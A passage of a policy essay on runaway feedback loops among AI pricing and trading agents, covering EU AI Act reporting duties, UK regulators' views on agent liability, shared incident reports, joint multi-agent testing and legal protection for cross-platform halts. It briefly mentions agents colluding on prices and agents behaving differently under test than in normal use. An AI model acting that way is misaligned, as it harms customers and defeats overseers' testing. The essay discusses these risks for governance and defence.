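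Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's commentary, lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of Article 73. The standard deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after the provider learns of it, or two days for serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. A loop running at four rounds an hour completes 1,440 rounds in 15 days, so these reports will rarely help stop a loop in progress, though they could help prevent later ones.

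Article 72 comes closest to an explicit duty to look for loops. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, "where relevant", to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. A provider could satisfy the requirement with a paragraph about compatibility unless the template asks for something more specific, such as a test that holds an agent's output fixed and records how other agents respond.

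The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These companies host many operators' agents, so they could provide useful warnings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 23 November, setting out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for financial services. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, firms must work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation and consider their own operational resilience, both of which concern a firm's own systems.

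Some existing duties therefore extend beyond a firm's own agent, but they mostly apply to trading firms, exchanges and makers of high-risk AI. None would have required either bookseller to look at how its program and its rival's were interacting.

### Who pays for agents' transactions

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found in November 2026 that accountability, liability and compensation remain unresolved when automated transactions go wrong. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The committee was considering agents that act for consumers, and it also considered restrictions some institutions have placed on these agents' access to customer accounts.

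Much of the current debate concerns disputes involving only one agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, considers who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying. In both cases there is at least an instruction or a fraudster to look for. If the law hasn't settled who is responsible in these cases, it is unlikely to have done so for a loop in which every agent followed its instructions.

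Regulators know that the rules may need to change. In her June speech, quoted in Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Breeden said that one of the biggest issues for agents that make payments is who is liable for erroneous or fraudulent transactions. She also doubted that firms could keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, among other things.

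Operators who share a marketplace can agree in advance on how to handle disputes. Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace's rules name arbitrators, define what counts as evidence, and allow time to cancel large deals. Without such rules, both sides may claim that their agents acted correctly, with no way to resolve the dispute. For feedback loops, the rules could also state how participants will divide a loss that nobody caused alone. An equal split would be crude, but cheaper than arguing about how much each of 120 agents contributed to the loop's gain.

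### Shared reports and joint tests

The shared incident reports that Reid and colleagues recommend would help when a failure spreads through many agents but harms only one organisation, because the others might otherwise never hear about it.

A duty to report "incidents" would probably not have brought the fly book's price to light, because neither seller thought it had an incident to report. A better rule would require operators to report any output far outside its usual range, whatever the cause. If both sellers had been required to report tenfold price rises to Amazon, Amazon would have received two reports about the same title within about a day of each other, when the book cost roughly $1,000.

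Firms may still keep quiet if their reports could be used against them in court. US aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar system could suit runaway loops, since most participants have done nothing wrong. It would work less well for tacit collusion, because a waived penalty doesn't make up for the profits a firm would lose by reporting it.

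For cases where every agent worked as intended, Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that requires sellers to tell it if their agents' reasoning logs show collusion, and to withdraw those agents. The marketplace would still have to monitor prices itself.

Joint testing could find some loops before they do harm. Reid and colleagues propose a shared test environment in which all participants must run their agents together. Without one, a firm can test against imitations of its counterparties' agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how those agents work.

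Testing agents two at a time wouldn't be enough. The three sellers described at the beginning looked safe in pairs, but runaway feedback developed when all three interacted. Twenty firms' agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it is more practical to run all twenty at once. If each firm updates its agent once a month, though, the test goes out of date about once every working day. A venue could rerun the test automatically after each update, but the test would still miss any agent that behaves differently in a test than in normal use.

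Once a joint test has shown a gain above 1, no participant can claim ignorance, and a court may ask what each of them did about it. This legal exposure makes the tests more valuable to everyone else but gives firms a reason to avoid them, so Reid and colleagues are probably right to make them mandatory.

### Halting several platforms at once

A loop that runs through several marketplaces can continue after one of them has halted. Reid and colleagues point out that most of the components for a halt across all of them already exist. Financial markets have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw faulty releases, and cybersecurity teams coordinate their responses to attacks. But nobody has brought the platforms together to combine these measures, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering such a halt.

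This uncertainty could discourage even a worthwhile halt. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, a halt costs businesses $1 million, and an unchecked loop would cost them $10 million. Halting is worthwhile because it saves them $2 million on average, twice what it costs. But if the businesses can sue over false alarms, whoever triggers the halt would owe $800,000 on average and receive none of the savings. Waiting is safer for that party as long as nobody can sue it for failing to act.

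Stock exchanges have better protection. US courts have given them immunity from private lawsuits over many regulatory acts, and in 2005 a federal appeals court applied that immunity to Nasdaq's cancellation of trades. In the EU, Article 48 of MiFID II requires a major venue that halts trading in a security to notify its regulator. Regulators can then decide whether other venues should halt too, so the first venue doesn't have to take responsibility for a wider halt.

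A similar arrangement could work for agent marketplaces, but someone would first have to decide which authority should receive the alert. Financial regulators are an obvious choice for payments and trading. For a loop between pricing agents on three shopping sites, there may be no authority with the staff to respond within an hour.

Legal protection would also need limits, because a marketplace could otherwise declare an emergency to take a rival's agents offline during the rival's busiest week. The law could protect only halts that follow published criteria, end within a few hours unless an authority extends them, and go to an independent reviewer afterwards. An operator that pauses only its own agents needs much less protection, though it may still owe compensation to customers whose orders it fails to fill.
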